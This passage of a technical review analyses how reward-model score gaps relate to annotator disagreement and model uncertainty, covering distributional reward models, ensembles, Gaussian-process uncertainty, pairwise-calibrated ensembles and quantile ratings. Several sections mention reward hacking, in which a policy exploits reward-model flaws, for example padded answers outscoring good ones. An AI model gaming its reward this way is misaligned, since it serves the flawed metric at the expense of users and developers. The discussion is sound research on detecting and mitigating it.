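| Skywork | MultiPref | Win probability | 0.84 | 0.76 |
| Nemotron | MultiPref | Gap | 7.33 | 3.48 |
| Bradley-Terry, majority labels | HelpSteer2 | Win probability | 0.75 | 0.67 |
| Bradley-Terry, all votes | HelpSteer2 | Win probability | 0.72 | 0.63 |
| Regression, majority labels | HelpSteer2 | Gap | 1.57 | 0.86 |
| Regression, all votes | HelpSteer2 | Gap | 0.68 | 0.34 |

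Every model had smaller gaps on ties than on agreed pairs, so the gap carries some information about how close two answers are. But Zhang and colleagues report that gaps on contested pairs were similar to those on agreed pairs, even for models trained on every vote. The regression model with majority labels had an average gap of 1.57 on agreed pairs, 1.22 on contested pairs and 1.34 on the strongly contested ones.

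"Similar" is a slight overstatement for this model, because 1.22 is about halfway between its averages for ties and agreed pairs. The increase from 1.22 to 1.34 is more worrying. If the test set had the same mix as the full dataset, about 120 of the 500 pairs were contested, 75 of them strongly. The other 45 would then have an average gap of about 1.0. The model therefore gave larger gaps, on average, to the contested pairs on which people held strong and opposite views. Averaging the annotators' ratings would tend to do the reverse. For example, if two people prefer one answer by 2 points and a third prefers the other by 2, the average difference is only 0.67.

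Most of these gaps are not large in absolute terms. A win probability of 0.79 corresponds to a gap of about 1.3, which is nowhere near the extreme values on RewardBench errors. The trouble is that contested and agreed pairs look alike. Nemotron is different: its average gap of 3.48 on ties would mean a win probability of 97% if someone read it as log-odds, although most annotators saw no difference worth a preference. (Nemotron's training combined regression with the Bradley-Terry loss, so that reading has less justification than usual.)

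### Using small gaps to find contested pairs

If contested pairs had smaller gaps, a developer could use gap size to find them. The researchers tested this with the AUROC, taking strongly contested pairs as the positives and treating a smaller gap as a sign of disagreement. They also measured accuracy against every individual vote. No model can get close to 100% accuracy this way, because any prediction on a contested pair contradicts some of the votes.

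| Model | Accuracy, MultiPref | AUROC, MultiPref | Accuracy, HelpSteer2 | AUROC, HelpSteer2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Skywork | 65.1% | 0.494 | | |
| Nemotron | 63.8% | 0.400 | | |
| Bradley-Terry, majority labels | 66.3% | 0.458 | 68.3% | 0.482 |
| Bradley-Terry, all votes | 64.8% | 0.438 | 67.8% | 0.489 |
| Regression, majority labels | | | 66.9% | 0.488 |
| Regression, all votes | | | 67.5% | 0.481 |

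All eight AUROCs are below 0.5, so small gaps did not help find contested pairs. Only Nemotron's 0.400 is clearly below chance, because only about 55 of the 500 pairs (11%) are contested, and with so few, an AUROC near 0.5 could be off by 0.08 in either direction. For Nemotron, a *large* gap would be the better predictor of disagreement, with an AUROC of 0.60.

The paper describes the negatives as high-agreement preferences but doesn't specify whether they include high-agreement ties. If they do, the test penalises a model for correctly giving those ties a gap close to 0, because it counts a small gap as a prediction that people disagree.

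The regression model's averages suggest that the negatives included ties. Its gaps were smaller on strongly contested pairs (1.34) than on agreed ones (1.57), so the AUROC should be slightly above 0.5 if all the negatives were agreed pairs. Assuming that the gaps in each group follow an exponential or half-normal distribution, the AUROC would be about 0.54 or 0.55 against agreed pairs alone and between 0.36 and 0.39 against ties alone. The reported 0.488 would be expected if roughly a third of the negatives were ties.

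Ties can't fully explain the AUROCs, however. Nemotron and the Bradley-Terry model with majority labels were tested on the same pairs, and both had gaps about half as large on ties as on agreed pairs, but their AUROCs were 0.400 and 0.458. If contested and agreed pairs had equal gaps, ties would have to make up over half of the negatives for Nemotron's AUROC to be as low as 0.400. That seems unlikely, since *ResponseRank* counts only 26% of MultiPref's individual votes as ties. Nemotron probably gives contested pairs somewhat larger gaps than agreed ones.

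### What four votes can show

Four votes are also a rough guide to whether a pair divides people. If a share p of the population prefers one answer and nobody calls a tie, the chance that n randomly drawn annotators split is

$$P(\text{split}) = 1 - p^n - (1-p)^n$$

For four annotators this gives:

| True share | Correct gap | Chance that four votes split |
|---|---|---|
| 0.50 | 0 | 88% |
| 0.60 | 0.41 | 84% |
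| 0.70 | 0.85 | 75% |
| 0.80 | 1.39 | 59% |
| 0.90 | 2.20 | 34% |
| 0.95 | 2.94 | 19% |

Suppose 80% of people prefer the long necklace reply. A model that gives it a score gap of 1.39 is right, but four annotators will split 59% of the time, making the pair look contested. When 70% of people prefer one reply, four annotators will be unanimous about a quarter of the time, making the pair look uncontested. The chance of a split rises with the number of annotators. When 80% of people prefer one reply, it is 48% with three annotators and 67% with five, so the shares of contested pairs in MultiPref and HelpSteer2 are not directly comparable.

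This limits how well any model could do on the test. If the true shares were spread evenly between 0 and 1, nobody called a tie, and a model's gap matched the share on every pair, the model's AUROC for telling split from unanimous pairs would be 0.80 rather than 1, because the votes vary by chance. If a quarter of the negatives were ties with gaps near 0, the AUROC would drop to about 0.60, and if three eighths were, it would be 0.50.

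Gaps can therefore match the annotator share perfectly and still produce a chance-level AUROC, if enough of the negatives are ties. The average gaps are better evidence because they keep ties separate. In the same imaginary population, the perfect model's average gap would be 2.1 on unanimous pairs and 0.9 on split ones, a drop of 57%. The regression model's gaps dropped by only 22% on contested pairs and 15% on strongly contested ones. The comparison is approximate because the regression model's gaps are differences in rating, not log-odds, but the noise in four votes doesn't seem enough to explain such a small drop.

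How the researchers selected pairs may explain some of the rest. A contested pair needs at least one significant preference, and a strongly contested pair needs one on each side, but an agreed pair can consist entirely of slight preferences. People rarely feel strongly about two answers that are nearly the same, so the rule probably selects contested pairs whose answers differ a lot. Many agreed pairs will have nearly identical answers, which get small gaps from almost any model. A fairer test would compare strongly contested pairs with agreed pairs that also had significant preferences. The gap would probably do better on that test. But a developer who takes a large gap as a sign of agreement doesn't know which pairs provoke strong feelings, so the mistake would be just as common in practice.

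### Models that predict a distribution of rewards

Zhang and colleagues' remedy is to predict a range of rewards for each answer, so that the model can represent disagreement separately from the average. Their "Mean-Var" model gives each answer a mean μ and a standard deviation σ. If the two rewards follow normal distributions with correlation ρ, their difference is also normal:

$$r_A - r_B \sim \mathcal{N}\big(\mu_A - \mu_B,\ \sigma_A^2 + \sigma_B^2 - 2\rho\,\sigma_A\sigma_B\big)$$

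Fixed thresholds convert this difference into the annotators' labels. A difference between −0.5 and 0.5 is a tie, one between 0.5 and 1.5 is a slight preference for A, and anything larger is a significant preference for A. The same thresholds with negative signs apply to preferences for B. The area under the curve in each interval is the predicted share of annotators who give that label.

Here are three invented pairs, with ρ set to 0:

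| Pair | Significantly A | Slightly A | Tie | Slightly B | Significantly B |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Equal means, each σ = 0.2 | 0% | 4% | 92% | 4% | 0% |
| Equal means, each σ = 2 | 30% | 13% | 14% | 13% | 30% |
| A ahead by 1, each σ = 1 | 36% | 28% | 22% | 11% | 4% |

A standard reward model would assign a gap of 0 to both pairs with equal means. The Mean-Var model can predict that nearly everyone will call one pair a tie and that people will split over the other.

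Training adjusts the means and standard deviations until the predicted shares p_k are close to the observed shares q_k. The loss is the Kullback-Leibler (KL) divergence, which is zero when they match:

$$\mathrm{KL} = \sum_k q_k \ln\frac{q_k}{p_k}$$

The correlation ρ accounts for people's tendency to judge similar answers similarly. The researchers set it to the share of annotators who called a tie, multiplied by a constant they chose on development data. They used ρ only in training, since a new pair has no votes to calculate it from.

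To find contested pairs, they calculate

$$|\mu_A - \mu_B| - \lambda(\sigma_A + \sigma_B)$$

and treat low values as a sign of disagreement. They tuned λ on 500 development pairs. With λ = 1, the first pair in the table gets −0.4 and the second −4. A pair with standard deviations of 2 and means 1.5 apart would get −2.5, so it would still look more contested than the tie despite its larger gap.

A second model, for HelpSteer2 only, predicts the probability of each rating from 1 to 5 for a single answer. Its measure of disagreement is the probability of a 1 multiplied by the probability of a 5. If 30% of people would give an answer a 1 and another 30% a 5, the product is 0.09. If 2% would give it a 1 and 60% a 5, the product is 0.012.

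| Model | Accuracy, MultiPref | AUROC, MultiPref | Accuracy, HelpSteer2 | AUROC, HelpSteer2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Earlier Mean-Var method | 53.3% | 0.549 | 57.4% | 0.573 |
| Mean-Var with KL loss | 66.4% | 0.615 | 68.4% | 0.582 |
| Rating classifier with KL loss | | | 65.9% | 0.648 |

The earlier method (Siththaranjan et al., 2023) learns only from which answer won, ignoring ties and the strength of preferences, and it does not fix the scale of the means and standard deviations. The new version's thresholds fix that scale, and its extra labels show whether a lack of preference comes from indifference or disagreement. Either difference could explain why the new version did better.

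The new Mean-Var model was as accurate as the Bradley-Terry models and much better at finding contested pairs, raising the AUROC on MultiPref from 0.458 to 0.615. The rating classifier did best on HelpSteer2 but was about two percentage points less accurate than Bradley-Terry. Ties may partly explain the improvement. If they were among the negatives, a model that can distinguish a tie from a split has an advantage over a single score gap, which cannot.

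An AUROC of 0.648 is still modest. Suppose 15% of pairs are strongly contested and the classifier's measure is normally distributed with the same spread in both groups. Flagging the 15% of pairs that look most contested would then find about 27% of the contested ones, compared with 15% for flagging at random. Later work has found similar results. For example, *Diffusion Reward Models* (2026) reports that its predicted distributions more often have several peaks on HelpSteer2 answers that divide annotators.

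### Language models as judges

The researchers ran a similar test on a language-model judge, using the judging prompt from the Arena-Hard benchmark. They counted how often the judge picked a winner instead of declaring a tie.

| Type of pair | MultiPref | HelpSteer2 |
|---|---|---|
| Agreed | 73.1% | 64.6% |
| Ties | 42.6% | 51.9% |
| Contested | 73.8% | 57.3% |
| Strongly contested | 76.0% | 65.0% |

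This comparison usefully keeps ties separate from agreed pairs. The judge named a winner less often when people saw little difference between the answers, but about as often on strongly contested pairs as on agreed ones. On HelpSteer2's contested pairs as a whole, it named a winner somewhat less often than on agreed pairs. The figures don't show how large the judge's margins were, and naming a winner on a contested pair isn't always a mistake. If annotators split 3 to 1, the judge may have picked the answer the majority preferred.

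The judge also consistently favored certain kinds of answers on contested pairs. When one answer complied with a request and the other refused, the complying answer won 68% of the time and lost 18%. When both refused, an answer that encouraged the user to seek professional help won 77% of the time, while one that plainly said it could not comply won only 22%. In a separate test with underspecified prompts, answers that covered several interpretations averaged 8.48 out of 10, and answers that asked for clarification averaged 6.94. A developer might reasonably prefer any of the strategies that did worse.

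Zhang and colleagues then used their rating classifier to look for divisive prompts in WildBench, a benchmark built from real user requests and scored by a language model. They averaged the classifier's measure of disagreement over the answers of five leading language models and read the 50 highest-scoring prompts. On 21 of them, some models complied and others refused, and WildBench's judge preferred a complying answer every time. Another eight prompts were underspecified. At least one model asked for clarification on six of these, and the judge preferred a different answer on five of the six. The researchers suggest that benchmark makers examine such prompts and remove them. The examples are convincing, but without a random sample of prompts for comparison, they don't show how much better than chance the classifier is at finding divisive prompts.

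### When contested pairs get large gaps

The Bradley-Terry model doesn't require contested pairs to have large gaps. If the gap on each pair accurately reflected the share of annotators who preferred each response, it would shrink as people divided more evenly. A small gap could then indicate disagreement, though ties would also get small gaps. The failure that Zhang and colleagues found therefore comes from trained reward models not matching the annotator share closely enough on contested pairs. Four conditions could cause this, some with stronger evidence than others.

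Majority aggregation is the explanation with the firmest theoretical support, because it gives a pair that split 3 to 1 the same training target as a unanimous one. The experiments partly confirm its effect. On MultiPref, the Bradley-Terry model's average win probability on agreed pairs was 0.79 when trained on majority labels and 0.67 when trained on every vote. But training on every vote also lowered win probabilities on ties. It made AUROC slightly worse on MultiPref and hardly changed it on HelpSteer2. So aggregation generally makes gaps larger, but removing it isn't enough to separate contested pairs from agreed ones.

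Some methods that keep annotators' votes still discard the clearest cases of disagreement. Fang and colleagues train on the share of annotators who prefer each answer, counting a tie as half a vote for each side, but they leave out every pair where the share is exactly 50%.

A model trained on every vote can also give a large gap to a pair that divides people if it relies on a feature that wins on average. Suppose 95% of people prefer the longer answer on two thirds of prompts, and people split evenly on the rest, including the necklace question. The longer answer then gets 80% of all votes. A model that can't distinguish the two kinds of prompt will score the longer answer 1.39 higher on every prompt. Its win probabilities will be right on average, but the necklace pair will have the same gap as a pair on which almost everyone agrees.

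This explanation is an inference, because Zhang and colleagues didn't measure gaps separately for each cause of disagreement. They did find that people often disagree about length, even though earlier work shows an overall preference for long answers, and the explanation depends on that pattern. The judge's consistent preference for complying answers is closer to direct evidence, but the judge is a language model that compares answers, not a reward model. The distributional models also show that an answer's text contains some clues to whether people will disagree. They used the same votes and starting model as the Bradley-Terry models, so part of the problem lies in what the standard loss trains the model to learn.

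Missing context about the user often causes disagreement, but it doesn't produce a large gap by itself. An annotator who reads the question about Schrödinger's cat has to guess how much physics the person knows. If half of the annotators imagine a beginner and half imagine a student, the votes split evenly and the gap that best fits them is 0. The gap becomes misleading when one kind of user dominates the training data. If 90% of annotators imagine a beginner, the simpler explanation gets a gap of 2.2, and it keeps that gap in a physics course where most students want the technical one, because the model's input is the same in both settings.

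It is well established that preferences depend on context. *Hidden Consensus* (2026) cites PRISM, a study with 1,500 participants from 75 countries, and research that attributes disagreement to ambiguity and differences in values as well as to mistakes. That this dependence on context leads to large score gaps is again an inference, because Zhang and colleagues tested their models on votes from the same datasets they trained on. They mention adding a description of the user to the prompt as a possible remedy.

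Finally, answers that differ noticeably tend to get different scores, whatever people think of them. Suppose a model adds half a point for every 100 words. The 356-word necklace reply would score about 1.5 points higher than the 53-word one on length alone, while a 60-word reply would score only 0.04 higher. People also have strong and opposite views about answers like the long one. The regression model's larger gaps on strongly contested pairs fit this explanation, but Zhang and colleagues didn't measure how much the answers differed. Confirming it would require comparing agreed and contested pairs whose answers differ by the same amount.

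## Estimating disagreement and lack of knowledge separately

A single score gap can't measure both how many people prefer an answer and how much the model has learned about that kind of question, so researchers have added a second number. In some methods this number estimates the model's lack of knowledge, and in others it estimates disagreement between people. The two estimates can look very similar because both are usually spreads.

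### Two ensembles with the same mean gap

Suppose a developer trains three reward models on the same comparisons from different random starting points, then uses each model to score the two necklace replies. In one ensemble, the long reply leads by 4, 5 and 6 points. In another, it leads by 5 and 11 points in two models and trails by 1 point in the third.

| Gaps | Mean gap | Standard deviation | Win probability from the mean gap | Mean of the three win probabilities |
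|---|---|---|---|---|
| 4, 5, 6 | 5 | 1 | 0.993 | 0.99 |
| −1, 5, 11 | 5 | 6 | 0.993 | 0.75 |

If the developer averages the gaps and then applies the logistic function, both ensembles give the same win probability. Averaging the win probabilities instead preserves part of the difference and gives 0.75 for the ensemble with gaps of −1, 5 and 11. But a model should also return 0.75 for a familiar pair on which 75% of people prefer the long reply. Only the spread among the ensemble members' predictions distinguishes these cases. By the variance decomposition given earlier, 63% of the variance is epistemic in the ensemble with gaps of −1, 5 and 11, compared with less than 1% in the other ensemble.

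The distinction affects whether to collect more comparisons. More comparisons of gift advice should bring the gaps of −1, 5 and 11 closer together, but they would not change a 75% preference that the model has already learned correctly.

### Why the spread of single scores can mislead

Developers often measure the spread of each reply's score instead of the spread of the gap. This can be misleading because training allows all the scores for a prompt to shift by the same constant. In the earlier example, one model scored the necklace replies 7 and 4 and another scored them 1 and −2. The standard deviation is 4.2 for each reply, although both models give a gap of 3.

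*RewardUQ* builds an interval around each mean score, for example two standard deviations either way, and counts a prediction as confident only if the two answers' intervals don't overlap. Here the long reply's interval would run from −4.5 to 12.5 and the short reply's from −7.5 to 9.5. These intervals allow any gap from −14 to 20, so the win probability could be almost anything between 0 and 1, even though the models agree exactly on the gap.

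One remedy is to measure the spread of the gaps, which is 0 here. The other is to centre the scores. The ensembles in *RewardUQ* do this by adding a penalty to the loss for each training pair:

$$\gamma\,\big(r_A + r_B\big)^2$$

Centring penalises the sum of the two scores but not their difference. Scores of 7 and 4 incur a penalty, while scores of 1.5 and −1.5, which have the same gap of 3, don't. If centring works perfectly, one score is half the gap and the other is minus half the gap, so their standard deviations add up to the gap's standard deviation. For example, if the gaps are −1, 5 and 11, each score has a standard deviation of 3 and the gap has a standard deviation of 6.

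Centring is only approximate on new prompts, because the penalty acts on training pairs. *RewardUQ* calls centring a crucial step that is often overlooked, but the best settings it found for some models had γ = 0. Measuring the spread of the gaps is safer, because the constants cancel on every pair.

### Distance from the training data

Xu and colleagues avoid the problem by having one model read both answers together. It returns a single logit g, which plays the role of the reward gap, so there are no separate scores to shift. They then divide g by a factor u that grows as a pair becomes less like the training data:

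$$P(A \succ B) = \sigma\!\left(\frac{g}{u}\right), \qquad u = \sqrt{1 + \lambda v}$$

Here v is the model's remaining uncertainty about g, given the pair's features. To calculate it, the researchers train the model for two epochs, freeze it, and go through the 6,766 training pairs once more to record which combinations of features the pairs cover. The method, a spectral-normalised Gaussian process, needs only one model and one pass per pair.

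The table shows how a logit of 3 changes in a simple case, with u calculated using the researchers' settings. In this case, some training pairs have exactly the same features as the new pair, and the rest have nothing in common with it. The matching pairs all have gaps near 0.

| Matching training pairs | u | Win probability |
|---|---|---|
| 400 | 1.05 | 0.95 |
| 40 | 1.4 | 0.89 |
| 5 | 3.0 | 0.73 |
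| 0 | 100 | 0.51 |

On real benchmarks the factor varies much less. It was above 1.30 for more than 40% of pairs in RewardBench and RM-Bench but above 1.45 for only about 2%. Even at 1.45, a logit of 3 gives a probability of 0.89 and a logit of 20 gives nearly 1. The size of u also depends on the choice of λ. If g has a normal distribution with variance v, the average win probability is close to the formula above with λ = π/8, or 0.39. Xu and colleagues set λ to 10. They report accuracy but not calibration, so u is best read as a ranking of pairs by familiarity.

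Sorting predictions into ten bins by reward difference allowed pairs with similar gaps to be compared. Uncertainty was higher on the two benchmarks than on HelpSteer2, the source of the training data. The HelpSteer2 figures cover both training and held-out pairs, and including the training pairs lowers u. The result supports the idea that equal gaps can be based on different amounts of relevant data.

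Accuracy also fell as u rose. Xu and colleagues used this to decide which pairs to send to DeepSeek-R1, and compared the results with those from sending the same number of randomly chosen pairs.

| Benchmark | Share sent to the judge | Accuracy, chosen by u | Accuracy, chosen at random |
|---|---|---|---|
| RewardBench | 9.2% | 89.2% | 87.5% |
| RewardBench | 24.1% | 90.6% | 88.2% |
| RewardBench | 42.5% | 91.6% | 89.1% |
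| RM-Bench | 10.7% | 71.6% | 70.0% |
| RM-Bench | 26.7% | 76.6% | 73.5% |
| RM-Bench | 44.1% | 81.9% | 77.1% |

Without the judge, accuracy was 87.3% on RewardBench and 68.0% on RM-Bench. Sending every pair to the judge raised it to 92.3% and 88.1%. Choosing pairs by u therefore gave most of that gain with fewer than half the calls. The chosen pairs took the judge longer on average, which suggests that they were harder, but choosing by u still saved time on RewardBench. Sending 9.2% of pairs by u took 245 seconds and gave slightly higher accuracy than sending 42.5% at random, which took 541 seconds. When 42.5% of RewardBench pairs were sent, however, random choice did better on the safety questions, with 91.6% accuracy compared with 90.0% for choice by u.

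The evidence from reinforcement learning is weaker. When u was used to select the 18% of comparisons sent to the judge during training, the resulting language model won 29.8% of its Arena-Hard comparisons, against 28.5% with random selection and 28.1% with no judge. The confidence intervals extend about two points either way, so these differences could be due to chance.

### Four methods compared

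*RewardUQ* compares four ways to estimate lack of knowledge:

- 20 small networks that each turn the same frozen language model's output into a score
- eight sets of extra weights (LoRA adapters) that each modify the language model throughout
- 20 passes through a DPO-trained model, with different parts of its final hidden state randomly switched off each time (dropout)
- one linear scoring layer with a Bayesian estimate of the uncertainty in its weights

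The researchers trained each method on three preference datasets and tested it on RewardBench. To rank the results, they rewarded confident correct predictions and penalised confident wrong ones. If w is the overall accuracy, and CT and CF are the shares of all predictions that are confident and correct, and confident and wrong, the ranking score is

$$\frac{CT}{w + 0.2(1-w)} - \frac{CF}{(1-w) + 0.2w}$$

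Suppose a model makes 100 predictions and gets 80 right. If all 100 count as confident, its score is 0.40. If only 60 of the correct predictions and 5 of the wrong ones count as confident, its score is 0.58. A useful interval can therefore raise the score without changing any predictions.

The Bayesian layer performed best in most settings, but the small networks did better when both were trained on UltraFeedback, a dataset of about 62,000 comparisons. The starting model mattered more than the method. Methods that kept the language model frozen did much better when that model was already a reward model, trained on about 26 million comparisons, than when it was a general language model.

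The Bayesian layer has a version of the shifting-score problem. Features that depend only on the prompt are the same for both answers, so they cancel out of the comparison and training can't reduce uncertainty about their weights. Those features still inflate the uncertainty of each answer's score. Calculating uncertainty from the difference between the two answers' features would remove this effect.

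In the two cases that *RewardUQ* examines most closely, general models with 0.6 billion and 4 billion parameters trained on UltraFeedback, every method had an ECE below 0.1. This is encouraging for gaps, because the ECE is calculated from the logistic function of the mean gap and ignores the spread. However, the search for settings had already excluded any with an ECE above 0.05 on validation data. The error of the intervals was even lower, under 0.01, but that measure penalises an interval only when the observed frequency falls outside it, so an interval from 0 to 1 on every pair would have zero error.

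The win probabilities of smaller models cluster around 0.5, but are slightly overconfident where they are far from 0.5. As models get larger, the ranking score improves less and less, which *RewardUQ* attributes to greater overconfidence. These remarks don't contradict each other, because "overconfidence" refers to win probabilities in the smaller models and to intervals that don't overlap in the larger ones. But they give no simple rule for how much to trust a gap based on model size.

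### Errors that ensemble members share

The spread of an ensemble's scores reveals only the errors on which its members differ. *Helping or Herding?* (Eisenstein, Nagpal and colleagues, 2023) compared ensembles whose members were pretrained separately with ensembles whose members differed only in fine-tuning. Both kinds improved on single reward models, and separate pretraining worked better. But neither eliminated reward hacking, in which a language model learns to exploit flaws in the reward, because all the members made similar errors.

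A simple model shows why adding members doesn't help. Let each member's gap be the true gap plus an error b that all members share and an error e_k of its own:

$$\Delta_k = \Delta_{\text{true}} + b + e_k$$

Suppose the shared error b has a standard deviation of 2 and each member's own error e_k has a standard deviation of 1. The gaps from a 20-member ensemble will have a standard deviation of about 1, but their mean will be off by about 2. Adding members improves the estimate of the spread but does not reduce b. Small networks on top of one frozen language model seem especially likely to share errors, since they all depend on the same features.

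Measuring distance from the training data can miss similar errors. A long, well-formatted wrong answer may closely resemble thousands of answers that won their comparisons. The model has plenty of data about such answers, and it learned the error from that data. Style can therefore produce large gaps on wrong predictions even when epistemic uncertainty is low.

### Hidden context

Disagreement between people can also mislead every member of an ensemble in the same way. Siththaranjan, Laidlaw and Hadfield-Menell (2023) use the term "hidden context" for anything that affects an annotator's choice but is missing from the model's input, such as the annotator's values or the kind of user they have in mind. They show that ordinary preference learning combines these contexts using the Borda count, a voting rule that ranks each option by its average share of the vote against the others.

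Suppose 60% of people rank the necklace replies long, medium, short, and 40% rank them medium, short, long. The long reply beats each of the others with 60% of the vote. The medium reply gets 40% against the long one and 100% against the short one, an average of 70%, so it wins the Borda count. With equally many votes on each pair, a Bradley-Terry model scores the medium reply 0.31 higher than the long one. It therefore predicts that the medium reply wins 58% of the time, though only 40% of people prefer it to the long one. More data of the same kind won't change this result, and ensemble members that have learned it well will agree on it.

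Siththaranjan and colleagues propose predicting a distribution of scores for each answer. A long reply that most people love but others dislike can then have a high mean and a wide spread. *RewardUQ* describes a mean-variance version, which draws each answer's reward from a normal distribution and applies the logistic function to the difference between two answers' rewards. A mean gap of 3 gives a win probability of 0.95 if the rewards don't vary, but about 0.8 if their difference has a standard deviation of 3. As the variation grows, the probability approaches 0.5.

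This lowers the win probability much as u does in Xu and colleagues' method, but here the variance represents differences between people or occasions. More data should make the estimate of that variance more accurate, not smaller. The variance is also hard to learn from choices alone, as the earlier Gaussian example showed, and in Zhang and colleagues' test this method was only slightly better than chance at finding contested pairs.

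### Matching the annotator share

Halpern, Procaccia and colleagues (2025), in *Pairwise Calibrated Rewards for Pluralistic Alignment*, use an ensemble to represent people directly. Each reward function r_j has a weight α_j and casts its whole vote for the answer it scores higher. The predicted annotator share is the total weight of the functions that favour an answer:

$$\hat{p} = \sum_j \alpha_j\,\mathbf{1}\big[r_j(A) > r_j(B)\big]$$

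An ensemble is pairwise calibrated if, for every pair of responses A and B, the share of its reward models that prefer A matches the share of annotators who prefer A. This is stricter than ordinary calibration, which only has to hold on average.

In such an ensemble, gaps of −1, 5 and 11 with equal weights predict that a third of people prefer the short reply. In an ensemble of reward models trained from different seeds, the same gaps suggest that the models haven't learned enough. So whether a spread measures disagreement or lack of knowledge depends on how the developer trained the members.

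In principle, a small ensemble is enough. Picking k annotators at random, as in an opinion poll, and using one reward function for each gives an average squared error of at most 1/(4k), or 0.01 with 25 functions. But this requires knowing each annotator's true reward function. Halpern and colleagues prove that finding a perfectly calibrated ensemble from the vote shares alone is computationally intractable in general (NP-hard), and use a step-by-step approximation instead.

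The procedure first trains one reward model on the observed vote shares. If 70% of annotators prefer the long reply and the model predicts 100%, its prediction is 30 points too high. The next model trains on this error, which pushes it towards the short reply. The procedure then adjusts the weight given to each model, ideally to 0.7 for the first model and 0.3 for the second, and repeats.

The reward functions need not correspond to real groups of people. If half of a population ranks three replies A, B, C and the other half ranks them C, B, A, every pair splits evenly. Every pair also splits evenly if people are spread equally over all six possible rankings. B is nobody's favourite in the first population and the favourite of a third of the second, but pairwise votes split the same way in both.

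The researchers trained ensembles of eight models on MultiPref, HelpSteer2, a set of Reddit summaries, and PersonalLLM, which uses model-based scores instead of human votes. On held-out prompts, ensembles of two to four models had a lower squared error than any single model limited to all-or-nothing votes, even one that always picked the majority's choice.

That bound is a low bar on two of the datasets. If a share s of annotators makes up the majority, the all-or-nothing model has an error of (1 − s)², while always predicting 50% has an error of (s − 0.5)². The difference is

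$$(1-s)^2 - (s-0.5)^2 = 0.75 - s$$

so always predicting 50% beats the bound whenever the average majority is below 75%.

| Dataset | Average majority | Advantage of always predicting 50% |
|---|---|---|
| MultiPref | 63% | 0.12 |
| HelpSteer2 | 74% | 0.01 |
| PersonalLLM | 76% | −0.01 |
| Reddit summaries | 84% | −0.09 |

Two equally weighted reward functions that disagree on every pair would always predict 50%. On MultiPref and HelpSteer2, they would beat the bound without containing any information about people's preferences. These averages cover the whole datasets, so the held-out prompts may differ a little. The Reddit result is better evidence that the ensembles learned how human votes divide, although that dataset has only 3,217 pairs.

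### Predicting a range of ratings

In *Uncertainty-Aware Reward Modeling for Stable RLHF*, Pan, Yang and colleagues (2026) train a reward model on ratings of single answers instead of comparisons. The model predicts several quantiles of the rating. For example, 90% of ratings should be at or below the 90% quantile. To train the model to predict that quantile, the loss is nine times as large for a prediction that is too low as for one that is too high by the same amount. They use the median as the answer's score and the distance between two quantiles as its uncertainty.

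The researchers then check the intervals on held-out ratings and widen or narrow them until about 90% of the ratings fall inside, a procedure called conformal prediction. This guarantees that, on average, the intervals contain 90% of the ratings for new answers of the same kind as the held-out ones. Guaranteeing 90% coverage for each individual answer requires stronger assumptions, including that the model learns the true quantiles as data grows. Neither guarantee holds under distribution shift, and the researchers acknowledge that severe shift during reinforcement learning may make the intervals less reliable.

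A wide interval may mean that the model has correctly learned that people disagree, although Pan and colleagues interpret it as a sign that the model is confused. If half of the annotators rate the long necklace reply 1 and half rate it 5, a good 90% interval has to cover both ratings, however much training data there is. The width therefore combines disagreement with errors in the model's predictions.

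Variation in each reply's ratings doesn't measure disagreement about a pair. Suppose one annotator rates the long and short replies 5 and 4, and a stricter one rates them 3 and 2. Each reply's ratings differ by 2 points, but both annotators prefer the long reply by 1 point. Similarly, the models in an ensemble can give each reply different scores but agree on the difference between the two replies.

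The main experiment measures the squared error of the predicted ratings on the half of the test answers with the narrowest intervals.

| Dataset | Random half, no uncertainty estimate | Best of the other methods | Quantile method |
|---|---|---|---|
| HelpSteer | 0.611 | 0.396 | 0.387 |
| UltraFeedback | 1.481 | 0.403 | 0.383 |
| PKU-SafeRLHF | 0.173 | 0.042 | 0.013 |

The quantile method did best on all three datasets, but by a small margin on two of them. Each method produces both the predicted ratings and the uncertainty estimates used to select the half, so a lower error could come from better predictions, better selection or both.

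Pan and colleagues also propose using the intervals in reinforcement learning. In the algorithm they start from, GRPO, a language model writes several answers to a prompt, and each answer's influence depends on how far its score is from the group average. In their illustration, a padded answer to a request for a brief tip scores 20 and a good short answer scores 8. The average of the four answers is 9, so training encourages the padded answer and slightly discourages the good one. Their method multiplies each answer's influence by

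$$\frac{\sigma^2_{\text{signal}}}{\sigma^2_{\text{signal}} + \sigma^2_{\text{noise}}}$$

where the signal variance is the estimated variance of true quality in the group, and the noise variance comes from the width of the answer's interval. If the noise variance is three times the signal variance, the multiplier is a quarter. The formula for the noise uses the full width of the interval where a normal distribution calls for half, which makes the noise variance four times too large. The paper claims that the method reduces reward hacking, but its main experiments test only the predicted ratings, and it leaves broader tests of reinforcement learning to future work.

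### Comparisons with the plain gap

All these methods require more work than the gap, which only takes subtracting one score from the other. None of the four studies tests whether its estimate does better than the plain gap on the same data. Xu and colleagues compare u with random choice. *RewardUQ* notes that other researchers use the margin to measure uncertainty but leaves it out of the experiments. Halpern and colleagues' bound applies only to models that vote all-or-nothing. Their first reward model learns the vote shares through the logistic function, so its win probabilities would have been a natural comparison. Pan and colleagues work with single answers, which have no gap.

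The missing comparison matters because the gap may do nearly as well. Xu and colleagues sent 44% of RM-Bench pairs to a judge and obtained 69% of the improvement from sending them all. In the CAMEL study, Zhu and colleagues re-examined the 41% of pairs with the smallest verdict margins and obtained about three quarters of the available improvement on the same benchmark. These results show that random choice is too weak a baseline, though they don't show that margins are better, because the models and judges differ.

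Xu and colleagues compared pairs with similar gaps and found that u differs between familiar and unfamiliar ones. This comes closest to showing that a second number adds something to the gap, but they did not show that predictions with a higher u are wrong more often when the gap is the same. For disagreement, Zhang and colleagues directly compared their distributional models with the plain gap, and the models were better at finding contested pairs.

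## Tests a reward gap must pass before it is used as confidence

Researchers use "calibrated" to describe several different properties of a reward model, each of which supports a different claim about the model's scores or score gaps.

| Property | Claim it supports |
|---|---|
| Accuracy rises with the gap | Predictions with large gaps are right more often than predictions with small ones |
| Win probabilities match frequencies | Of all predictions made at 80%, about 80% are right |
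| Scores share one scale across prompts | One cut-off works for answers to different prompts |
| Scores match ranks within a prompt | An answer with a score of 0.9 beats 90% of a given language model's answers |
| Win probabilities match the annotator share on every pair | At 0.80, 80% of a stated group prefers the answer |

*WildReward* describes calibration as a positive correlation between accuracy and confidence, but it reports expected calibration error (ECE), which measures how closely predicted probabilities match observed frequencies. A shared scale across prompts matters for single scores, but it adds little to the gap between two responses to the same prompt, because subtracting their scores cancels any constant specific to that prompt.

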